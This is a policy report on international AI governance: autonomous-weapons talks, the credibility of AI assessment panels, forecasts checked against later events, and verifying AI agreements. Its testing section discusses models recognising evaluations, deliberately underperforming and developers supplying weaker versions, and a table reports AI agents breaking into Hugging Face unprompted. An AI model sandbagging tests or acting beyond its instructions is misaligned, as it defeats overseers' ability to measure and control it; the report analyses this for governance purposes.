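The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September. The most technical passage in the July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep that passage. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version omitted all four terms and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

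According to another United Nations transcript, the chair had told delegates on the last Thursday that some of them did not regard these as agreed terms in the law of war. He had also removed a paragraph because some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened their existing duties. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, he said the remaining technical requirement was that people must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

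The governmental experts needed every delegation's consent to keep the word "predictable", whereas an independent panel could have reported that unpredictable weapons are hard to use lawfully and noted any dissent. But Russia and the United States accepted the final text, including its requirement for human judgement and control, which gives it a weight that no independent report would have. Russia's delegate called the report substantive and hoped the review conference would endorse it.

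Governments still attached conditions. Türkiye recorded that the text created no new obligations and should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations at the review conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

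The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings during the week, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. After talking through the night, the delegates reached a compromise on 21 November that gave the group of governmental experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

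This goes further than the 2023 mandate because the group is now supposed to produce an instrument rather than list what one might contain. It falls short of the binding agreement that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted by the end of 2026. A month earlier, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution that the ICRC interprets as calling for negotiations.

### Advice from outside the delegations

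Of the outside experts, the ICRC has most clearly influenced the group's texts. In 2014 it introduced the term "critical functions" to distinguish choosing and attacking targets from harmless automation such as navigation, and by 2021 the chair was using the term. In 2025 it proposed restoring the word "identify" and adding a clause to stop governments from arguing that a weapon is not autonomous because people set its target profile. The December draft included both changes.

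The ICRC had much less success with limits on the weapons themselves than with its vocabulary, which governments seem to have found easier to accept. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and radars. That would exclude a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers but stops being one when they get off, perhaps between a weapon's launch and its strike. The chair's drafts of May and December 2025 included this restriction. The draft report of July 2026 contained neither the restriction nor the ban on targeting people.

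UNIDIR has concentrated on helping delegates think through cases. It ran four morning workshops during the group's last session, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Delegates worked through realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and discussed whether using an autonomous weapon in each would be lawful. Invented scenarios avoid the problem of secret data, but they can't show how often a real weapon attacks the wrong target. The workshops' influence on the wording of the final report is also hard to trace.

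The Dutch government launched the Global Commission at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, and Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The commission considered military AI in general, including software that recommends targets to a human commander. The governmental group excludes such software because the software does not itself apply force. The commission could not compel armies or manufacturers to show it anything.

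*Responsible by Design*, the commission's September 2025 report, argued that developers should build legal and ethical requirements into military AI from the beginning. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch, the governmental group removed references to design and development from its text. The commission's main idea had little visible effect in the group, even though the Netherlands had launched the commission and chaired the group. The removal does not prove that governments considered the commission's advice and rejected it.

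### Would a scientific panel help?

None of these bodies is responsible for establishing how reliably autonomous weapons work. A scientific panel could do this and address several questions from the group's disputes. Ireland's point about time and distance, for example, is partly a matter of measurement. Researchers could also examine Russia's claim that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm in war.

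A scientific panel could explain which conditions affect a weapon's error rate and how to test for them. In a hypothetical example, a weapon recognises 90 per cent of missile launchers and mistakes only 1 per cent of civilian trucks for launchers. In an area with 10 launchers and 1,000 trucks, it would identify 9 launchers and 10 trucks as targets, so more than half of its targets would be civilian. In a desert with 10 launchers and 20 trucks, it would probably not mistake any trucks for launchers. A government told only that the weapon is "99 per cent accurate" with trucks would therefore know very little about the risk to civilians. Even with the panel's advice, governments would still have to decide what error rate to accept.

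The strongest objection is that the main disagreements are legal and political. Sari and the ICRC, for instance, disagree about the Harpy on a point of law that no experiment could settle. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The ICRC holds that people must make this judgement before they activate the weapon and cannot delegate it to a machine, so it wants strict limits on targets, area and duration. Sari replies that attackers have to verify the particular object they are about to hit. When the weapon chooses that object after launch, people cannot complete the verification beforehand, and the machine must do part of it. On his reading, the ICRC's principle would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

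Secrecy is a further obstacle. Armies and manufacturers hold the test results, and Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the group's report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Outsiders can struggle to establish even basic facts. UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used in Libya in 2020 could "fire, forget and find" their targets, but Sari points out that their account does not establish how much of the targeting the drones did on board. A crater looks much the same whether a person or a computer chose the target, so investigators have no equivalent of the seismic records used to detect nuclear tests.

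A panel would probably not have changed the result in November. Russia's delegate had said in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and the consensus rule required Russia's agreement. A panel could still be useful before 2028, especially to governments that have no weapons laboratories and must otherwise rely on what the major military powers tell them. Its mandate would need to be limited to estimating how such systems perform and fail, not ruling on which are acceptable. The General Assembly could create it by majority vote, as it did the panel on nuclear war, but the armies with the best data could still refuse to share them.

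## Credibility of the AI panels

A government may ignore a panel's findings because it does not believe them, because it thinks the panel's process is unfair, or because the findings have no bearing on its decisions. Researchers call the missing qualities credibility, legitimacy and relevance. David Cash, William Clark and colleagues distinguished the three in a 2003 study of how science influences environmental decisions, using the word "salience" for relevance.

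They also argued that raising one of these qualities can lower another. A panel that publishes within weeks of an incident can reach ministers before they decide what to do, but outside experts have less time to find its mistakes. Governments that can edit a panel's text are more likely to accept it, but readers may wonder what the scientists originally wrote.

### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

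The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more influence over its text than either international AI panel does. Governments agree on the outline of each report, nominate many of the authors and comment on drafts, but scientists write the chapters. Government delegates then meet the lead authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters.

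A government that has accepted a sentence in this way cannot easily dismiss it later as foreign opinion. But approval binds governments only loosely. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference in Poland "welcome" the report.

Government delegates can also cut passages they dislike from a report's summary. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report, complained that governments had removed about three quarters of the summary's section on that subject. They did not change the chapter, but few ministers read the chapters.

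The process is also slow. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations says the IPCC's cycle takes six to seven years and its biodiversity counterpart's takes three. He adds that the long cycles allow extensive review, and that the climate reports have become harder to approve as the subject has become more political. An AI assessment that began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and followed the IPCC's schedule would come out in late 2028 at the earliest.

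### Who chooses the experts, pays for the work and edits the text

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; an elected bureau selects them | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call; the General Assembly appoints them |
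| Money and staff | Mainly voluntary contributions from governments | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila provide the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contribute; UN staff provide the secretariat |
| Review of drafts | Outside experts and governments | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | The panel's own members; wider consultation was to follow the first report |
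| Conflicts of interest | Authors make confidential declarations, which a standing committee examines | The report lists contributors' affiliations | Members must declare their interests; the first report contains no declarations |
| Control of the text | Governments approve the summary, with the authors' agreement | The chair and writers | The panel |

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's work as they do the IPCC's. According to the UN's FAQ, however, the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

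The doubts about companies are harder to settle. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. People who build advanced models have unpublished knowledge that should make the panel's account more accurate, but they also have an interest in how the panel describes their employers' products.

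The panel works by broad consensus, and its first report does not explain how many objections would keep a finding out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether four members could block a finding, even though they would lose a vote against the other thirty-six.

Other international bodies disclose their experts' interests more openly than the UN panel does. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, and that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. They want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee that could exclude members from particular discussions. Their own article discloses that Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that the website that published the article has received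 money from Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the panel's donors.

The panel names its donors but does not disclose the amounts they gave or any conditions they attached. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) observes that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for many institutions meant to serve the Global South. The Fudan commentators consider this acceptable if the donors share knowledge and control as well as money. Tucker and colleagues would rather pool the contributions, so that nobody could connect one government's money with a particular report.

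They also want to separate the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from its secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates. Oweke recalls that governments had not wanted to give that office the job. The panel is partly safeguarded because the three people who help with drafting answer to it on substance and to the United Nations University on administration.

The *International AI Safety Report* depends on British support, and the UK government published the 2025 edition. But Bengio wrote in that edition that Britain had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The report also marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk to help readers judge the industry's influence.

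### Developing countries and the Global North

When governments negotiated the UN panel's founding resolution in 2025, nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, but they disagreed about protecting it from governments. Developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Global North countries strongly opposed any such channel. This account comes from Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so it may favor their side.

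The developing countries had a reasonable concern about legitimacy. Fudan University cites a UN count of 118 countries that have taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. Their governments may doubt that experts they cannot guide will study the problems that matter to them, such as AI that works poorly in local languages.

The northern countries' position protected the panels' credibility. A government that wanted to suppress a finding about surveillance could use any channel open to a government with a fair question about farming. The cuts to the IPCC's 2014 summary suggest that governments would use a channel this way.

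The northern countries largely got the wording they wanted in the reports. But governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would decide its rules of procedure. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 governments would review each annual report. Any member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. People with direct ties to industry or government could not sit on the main expert committee, but they could contribute through working groups and an advisory council.

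This would have been faster than the IPCC's process, because no single government could have held up a report. However, 27 governments could have overruled the scientists on a matter of fact, which IPCC delegates cannot do if the authors object. The resolution governments eventually passed does not include such a council.

### American and Chinese responses

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the forty members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour.

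Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to UN attempts to regulate or stifle AI. The panel had not yet published anything, so she was objecting to its legitimacy, which more accurate reports would not resolve. The panel has no power to regulate. But according to The National, when it released its first report in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that governments should not wait to set common rules. A sceptical official could easily see the panel's science and Guterres's political appeal as parts of one campaign. Two American professors sit on the panel despite their government's opposition.

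The United States backed the first *International AI Safety Report*, and a Commerce Department official, Saif Khan, sat on its advisory panel. The administration changed before the 2026 edition. Bengio said that American officials commented on drafts of that edition but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they disliked the content or were withdrawing from international projects in general, as they did from the World Health Organization that January. Several American AI companies still reviewed the draft.

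China has supported both projects. It nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the first report's advisory panel and stayed on the list for the second. The UN panel's two Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Haitao Song, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai. China Daily (2026) reported the UN panel's findings without criticism, and the Fudan commentators praised the panel for giving the Global South a larger voice and for recognising Chinese open models.

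China gives up little by supporting the two projects, because neither prescribes policy and the UN panel does not cover military AI. Nobody yet knows how Beijing would respond to a finding that seriously embarrassed it. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, but no Chinese company is on the list of reviewers for 2026.

### Objections to the UN panel's evidence and priorities

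The UN panel warned that developers run many of the safety tests on their own models. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel then relied heavily on evidence from developers, or from organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrected for this. One of their examples is the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The best-known estimates come from METR, which is not a developer but sometimes depends on companies for early access to models. The objection is stronger for scores that companies report themselves.

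Critics also argue that the panel gave too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of its best-known members. This seems overstated, since most of the report deals with other subjects. But the panel could answer the criticism more fully by explaining how it chose and ranked its topics.

Another complaint is that the panel treated existing laws as unfit for frontier models, and that this might encourage governments to act by decree. Tucker and colleagues cite a US export-control order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. The order preceded the panel's report, so it is an example of the danger but not evidence that the panel contributed to it.

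### Consensus and dissent

In 1959 the American, Soviet and British delegations each published their own conclusions about detecting nuclear tests. The UN panel instead publishes one text, and its co-chair Maria Ressa said in July that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included. The members declare their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

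Readers can be fairly sure that a finding accepted by most of forty experts from 37 countries is not the view of one faction. But requiring majority acceptance favours findings that are old enough for everyone to know the evidence, or vague enough for everyone to accept. It is also hard to reconcile with the panel's task of documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for playing down its internal disagreements and want it to set out competing views and use defined terms for uncertainty. The IPCC already uses such terms; "likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 per cent.

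The *International AI Safety Report* describes disagreement more openly. The 2025 edition reports that some experts considered loss of control within several years implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. Bengio and colleagues included numerical forecasts in the 2026 edition. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and generalists with good forecasting records gave 8 per cent.

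Some of the ranges are too wide to be very useful. For progress over the coming months and years, the 2025 edition gave a range from "slow to extremely rapid", which almost any outcome would fit.

Members of the UN panel also try to protect its credibility through the language they use. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ressa and Barral resisted such language at an event on 21 September. Ressa complained that people describe AI risk either as the end of humanity or as nothing to worry about. Bengio wanted to separate established findings from extrapolation, on which experts are divided. He warned that people who shout about the risks invite others to shout back, according to The Straits Times.

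The appeal for calm carried more weight because Bengio, who has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's survival, also made it. Listeners might have discounted it if it had come only from a Google DeepMind executive. None of the three said the risks were small.

### Three statements checked against events

Careful language does not guarantee accuracy. Readers can now compare statements in the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* with what has happened since.

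| Statement | Date of report | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot independently carry out multi-day projects | January 2025, repeated in February 2026 | A model tested in March 2026 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours |
| There is a 50 per cent chance that AI will solve 55 per cent of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030 | February 2026 | The best FrontierMath score had reached 88 per cent by July 2026 |
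| AI cannot yet carry out a fully autonomous cyberattack | February 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to |

The statement about multi-day projects was correct in January 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best model of December 2024 could do software tasks that took a person about 40 minutes. This figure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

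By February 2026 the statement was nearly out of date. The second edition put the limit at just over two hours, but a model available by January had reached about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the report, reached about 12 hours. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March and estimated at least 16 hours, or two working days, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

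These estimates are rough. The range for Mythos was 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and a 50% chance of success is not good enough for many jobs. Still, the broad direction is clear. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported for METR in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

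The recent gains may be even more impressive than the hours suggest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the progress since the first report has been in the harder range.

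The mathematics forecast, which came from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts, was wrong by the widest margin. AI passed the level expected for 2030 within five months of the report's publication. The 88 per cent score comes from the UN panel, which did not limit it to undergraduate-level problems. Those are easier, so the score on them was probably at least as high.

On cyberattacks, the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* gives the report's reasoning that AI systems could not yet carry out long, multi-stage tasks. The break-in at Hugging Face came five months after publication.

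In all three cases the reports came to understate what AI could do. Three statements are a small sample, and the ones about what AI "cannot" do described the present, so they were bound to become outdated. Delay is part of the problem. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, two months before the edition appeared. Work on the first edition also ended before publication, on 5 December 2024, and in the interval OpenAI announced results from its o3 model that Bengio had to describe in an added note. The results included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, which he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

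The need to satisfy many contributors may have made the writers more cautious, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predictions she made alone. On 14 January she expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March she considered her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

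By contrast, the 2025 report appears to have overestimated the growth in computing power. It projected that, if trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with about 100 times as much computation as the largest models of 2023. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Common estimates for the largest runs of 2023 range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵, so the increase was roughly 10 to 25 times. Companies often keep these figures secret, so a larger run may exist.

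Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slowdown in very large training runs to a shortage of chips and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months. Developers instead improved their models partly by training them further after the initial run and letting them compute for longer before answering. A government that tracked only the size of training runs would have underestimated how quickly AI was improving.

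## Checkable claims for an international agreement on AI

Researchers have worked out in some detail how rival states could check each other's AI development, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has never been tested against someone determined to cheat. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to confirm both that a country used its declared AI chips as it said and that it has no large undeclared stock of them. The evidence could come from the chips, devices attached to them and the people who work with them.

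A checkable claim about AI needs the same parts as one about nuclear tests. Here are four hypothetical clauses with those parts filled in as far as current research allows:

| Quantity and threshold | Instrument | Confidence | Assumption about cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No undeclared site has the power of more than 10,000 H100 chips | Satellite images, electricity and sales records | Fairly high for sites in the open | Nobody has disguised a site |
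| A training run used fewer than 10²⁷ operations | Chip counts, power sensors, reruns of samples | Low from power alone, better with reruns | Inspectors know about all the chips |
| A model fails a named cyberattack test in 9 of 10 attempts | The test, with fixed tools and running time | Low | Neither the model nor its developer is holding back |
| A developer ran the required safety tests before release | Logs, inspectors, staff reports | No published estimate | The logs are genuine and staff will talk |

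### The number and location of chips

Inspectors can count chips much as they count missiles, and few companies make the advanced ones. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners could also register their chips and locations with a central regulator, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests.

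Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. It was looking for large sites, so a government would probably find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

Satellite images can reliably identify only large data centres. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level.

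A government could disguise a site's heat and power use, or spread its chips over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites near the upper end of that range would be hard to hide.

Whether a hidden site of 10,000 chips matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Four published proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or, in two cases, 10²⁷ operations. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, enough to break the two lower limits, but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites could therefore help to police the highest limit but not the lowest.

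A full register of chips would show a rival where a country keeps its military and intelligence computers. China might also have to declare chips its companies obtained in breach of American export controls. Inspections of chip factories could expose designs, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a small team of experts from each country under strict security.

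### The computation used in a training run

An inspector who knows the hardware can estimate the computation with one multiplication:

operations = number of chips × top speed of a chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve. They lose the rest mostly by waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose that an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations, about twice the largest run known in mid-2026. A government declares that a company trained a model on 300,000 H100s for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At full speed the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations, so the result depends on the utilisation:

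| Utilisation | Operations | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 22% below |
| 35% (declared) | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 9% below |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁷ | 4% above |
| 45% | 1.17 × 10²⁷ | 17% above |

The run exceeds the limit if utilisation is above 38.6 per cent. An inspector who knew the exact number of chips and days could therefore still be unable to tell whether the company had kept to the limit. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, a range that includes values both below and above 38.6 per cent.

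A chip's top speed is also open to dispute. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so the parties would have to agree on which operations count, just as test-ban negotiators had to specify a magnitude scale.

As a cross-check, the developer could disclose how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has and how many tokens (fragments of text) it learned from. In the simplest designs, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 75 trillion tokens therefore needs 9 × 10²⁶ operations, which fits the declaration. But companies guard these figures closely, and a match wouldn't show what else the chips were doing. If they really ran at 45 per cent, they had about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations to spare for a second, undeclared job.

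In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia's A100, an older chip, to calculate how much hidden work of this kind a record of electricity use would fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the declared machines' capacity. A cheat who matched the energy use of the declared work could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 if inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions in the study.

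These fractions can be applied roughly to the example if capacity is taken to mean 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations. A company that hid 0.41 of that would have more than 10²⁷ operations, enough for a second run over the limit, so power records alone would be of little use. Hiding even 0.059 would give it about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to push the declared run just over the limit. Inspectors could clear the run only if the company declared no more than about 8.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An agreement could therefore set the permitted declaration about 15 per cent below the real limit.

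Inspectors would rerun the work by taking saved copies of the partly trained model and repeating some of the training steps between them. If 5 per cent of the declared steps were false, 60 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false step. The inspectors would need a computer that both sides trusted, and they would have to allow for small rounding differences between runs. They would also handle the model, the code and the training data, which are the secrets a company most wants to keep from a rival country.

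Other researchers are trying to reduce that exposure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's data traffic for later checking, but the device is so far only a schematic design. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 to look for training hidden among work declared as serving users. Its measurements come from one type of chip on a test bench, so a real data centre would be a much harder test.

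Chips could also produce evidence of what they have computed, using a sealed area that the owner cannot alter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this needs more research before a regulator could rely on it, and cites an earlier judgement that detailed checks were not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data. China would also have to trust security features designed by an American company.

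### A score on a dangerous-capability test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so its test scores may be less reliable evidence than a seismogram of an explosion, which sends out the same waves whether or not anyone is recording them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, which could make such changes in behaviour harder to notice.

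A model can recognise a test without this changing the result. Anthropic looked for signs that test awareness affected Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour and found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In these transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave almost no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

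Models can behave differently in tests than in real use, and the direction of the difference isn't obvious. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for, yet respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if models behaved better when tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models, but a treaty with a threshold needs more than a ranking.

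These studies were mostly about how models tend to behave. A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do, and the main worry there is that the model will deliberately do badly. The developer could also cause a poor result, by training the model to fail or by handing over a weaker version.

Capability also depends on the tools, instructions and running time that testers allow. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI limited one set of cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, though it had used up to 100 million in other experiments. The institute thought a higher limit and better supporting software would raise the scores. Nobody has a reliable formula for converting a score at 2.5 million tokens into one at 100 million, whereas seismologists can correct for a less sensitive instrument because they know how sensitivity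 affects its readings.

The number of attempts also affects how much a test result shows. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, an early version of Claude Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the first result is compatible with a true success rate of 7 to 65 per cent, and the second with 26 to 88 per cent. The later version was probably better, since it also passed a simulation that no model had passed before, but the 32-step test alone does not establish that.

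A model that breaks into a simulated network during a test can do so under those conditions. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might succeed next week with better tools. Governments could therefore use such tests to trigger a meeting when a model crosses a threshold, but they could not safely use them to certify that a model is harmless.

Testing a rival's model would expose secrets on both sides. The inspectors would learn how well the model can attack computers, and the developer would learn which attacks the inspectors know about. A developer who saw the test questions could also prepare its next model for them.

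### Compliance with a safety procedure

Some promises about procedure are easy to check, while others are almost too vague to check. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains both kinds. Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November. The developers promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. An inspector could check this by asking for a demonstration and timing it. Their promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" gives an inspector nothing to measure.

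A company's conclusions about risk are harder to check than the steps it took. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, for example, that severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also describes the company's monitoring and review, and lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An outsider could check whether the reviews took place, but would have to use judgement to decide whether "very unlikely" is right.

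The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's thresholds for biological risk in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce work done with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed the next threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what number would have crossed it, as a rival government would.

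Checking these claims relies mostly on documents and people. A company can forge logs or run the required tests carelessly, and only its staff may know. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but cannot say how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each of 50 people independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if only five people knew.

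An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Checking an AI company's procedures would reveal its unreleased models, its security weaknesses and the names of its staff. Companies might accept that from their own government, but probably not from a foreign one.

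### A joint technical group before any treaty

Of the four claims, the ones about chips and computation are closest to being checkable, and checks on both could improve with practice. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes in which companies and government AI institutes test the equipment while other experts try to defeat it. A standing international group could run such trials before any treaty, as the seismologists did from 1984.

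The group would have frequent training runs to practise on, much as seismologists have frequent earthquakes. It could use models whose weights are already public, so that nobody had to reveal a secret. One team could declare a training run and secretly add a second job, and another could try to detect the second job from power readings and reruns. Institutes in several countries could also give the same model the same test and measure how much their scores differed. The group would report the error rates, and governments would decide whether they were acceptable.

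No government has created a group like this. The nearest official proposal is the declaration that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched at the UN on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, though news reports counted 22 countries. The signatories asked UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the same day, dpa-AFX reported.

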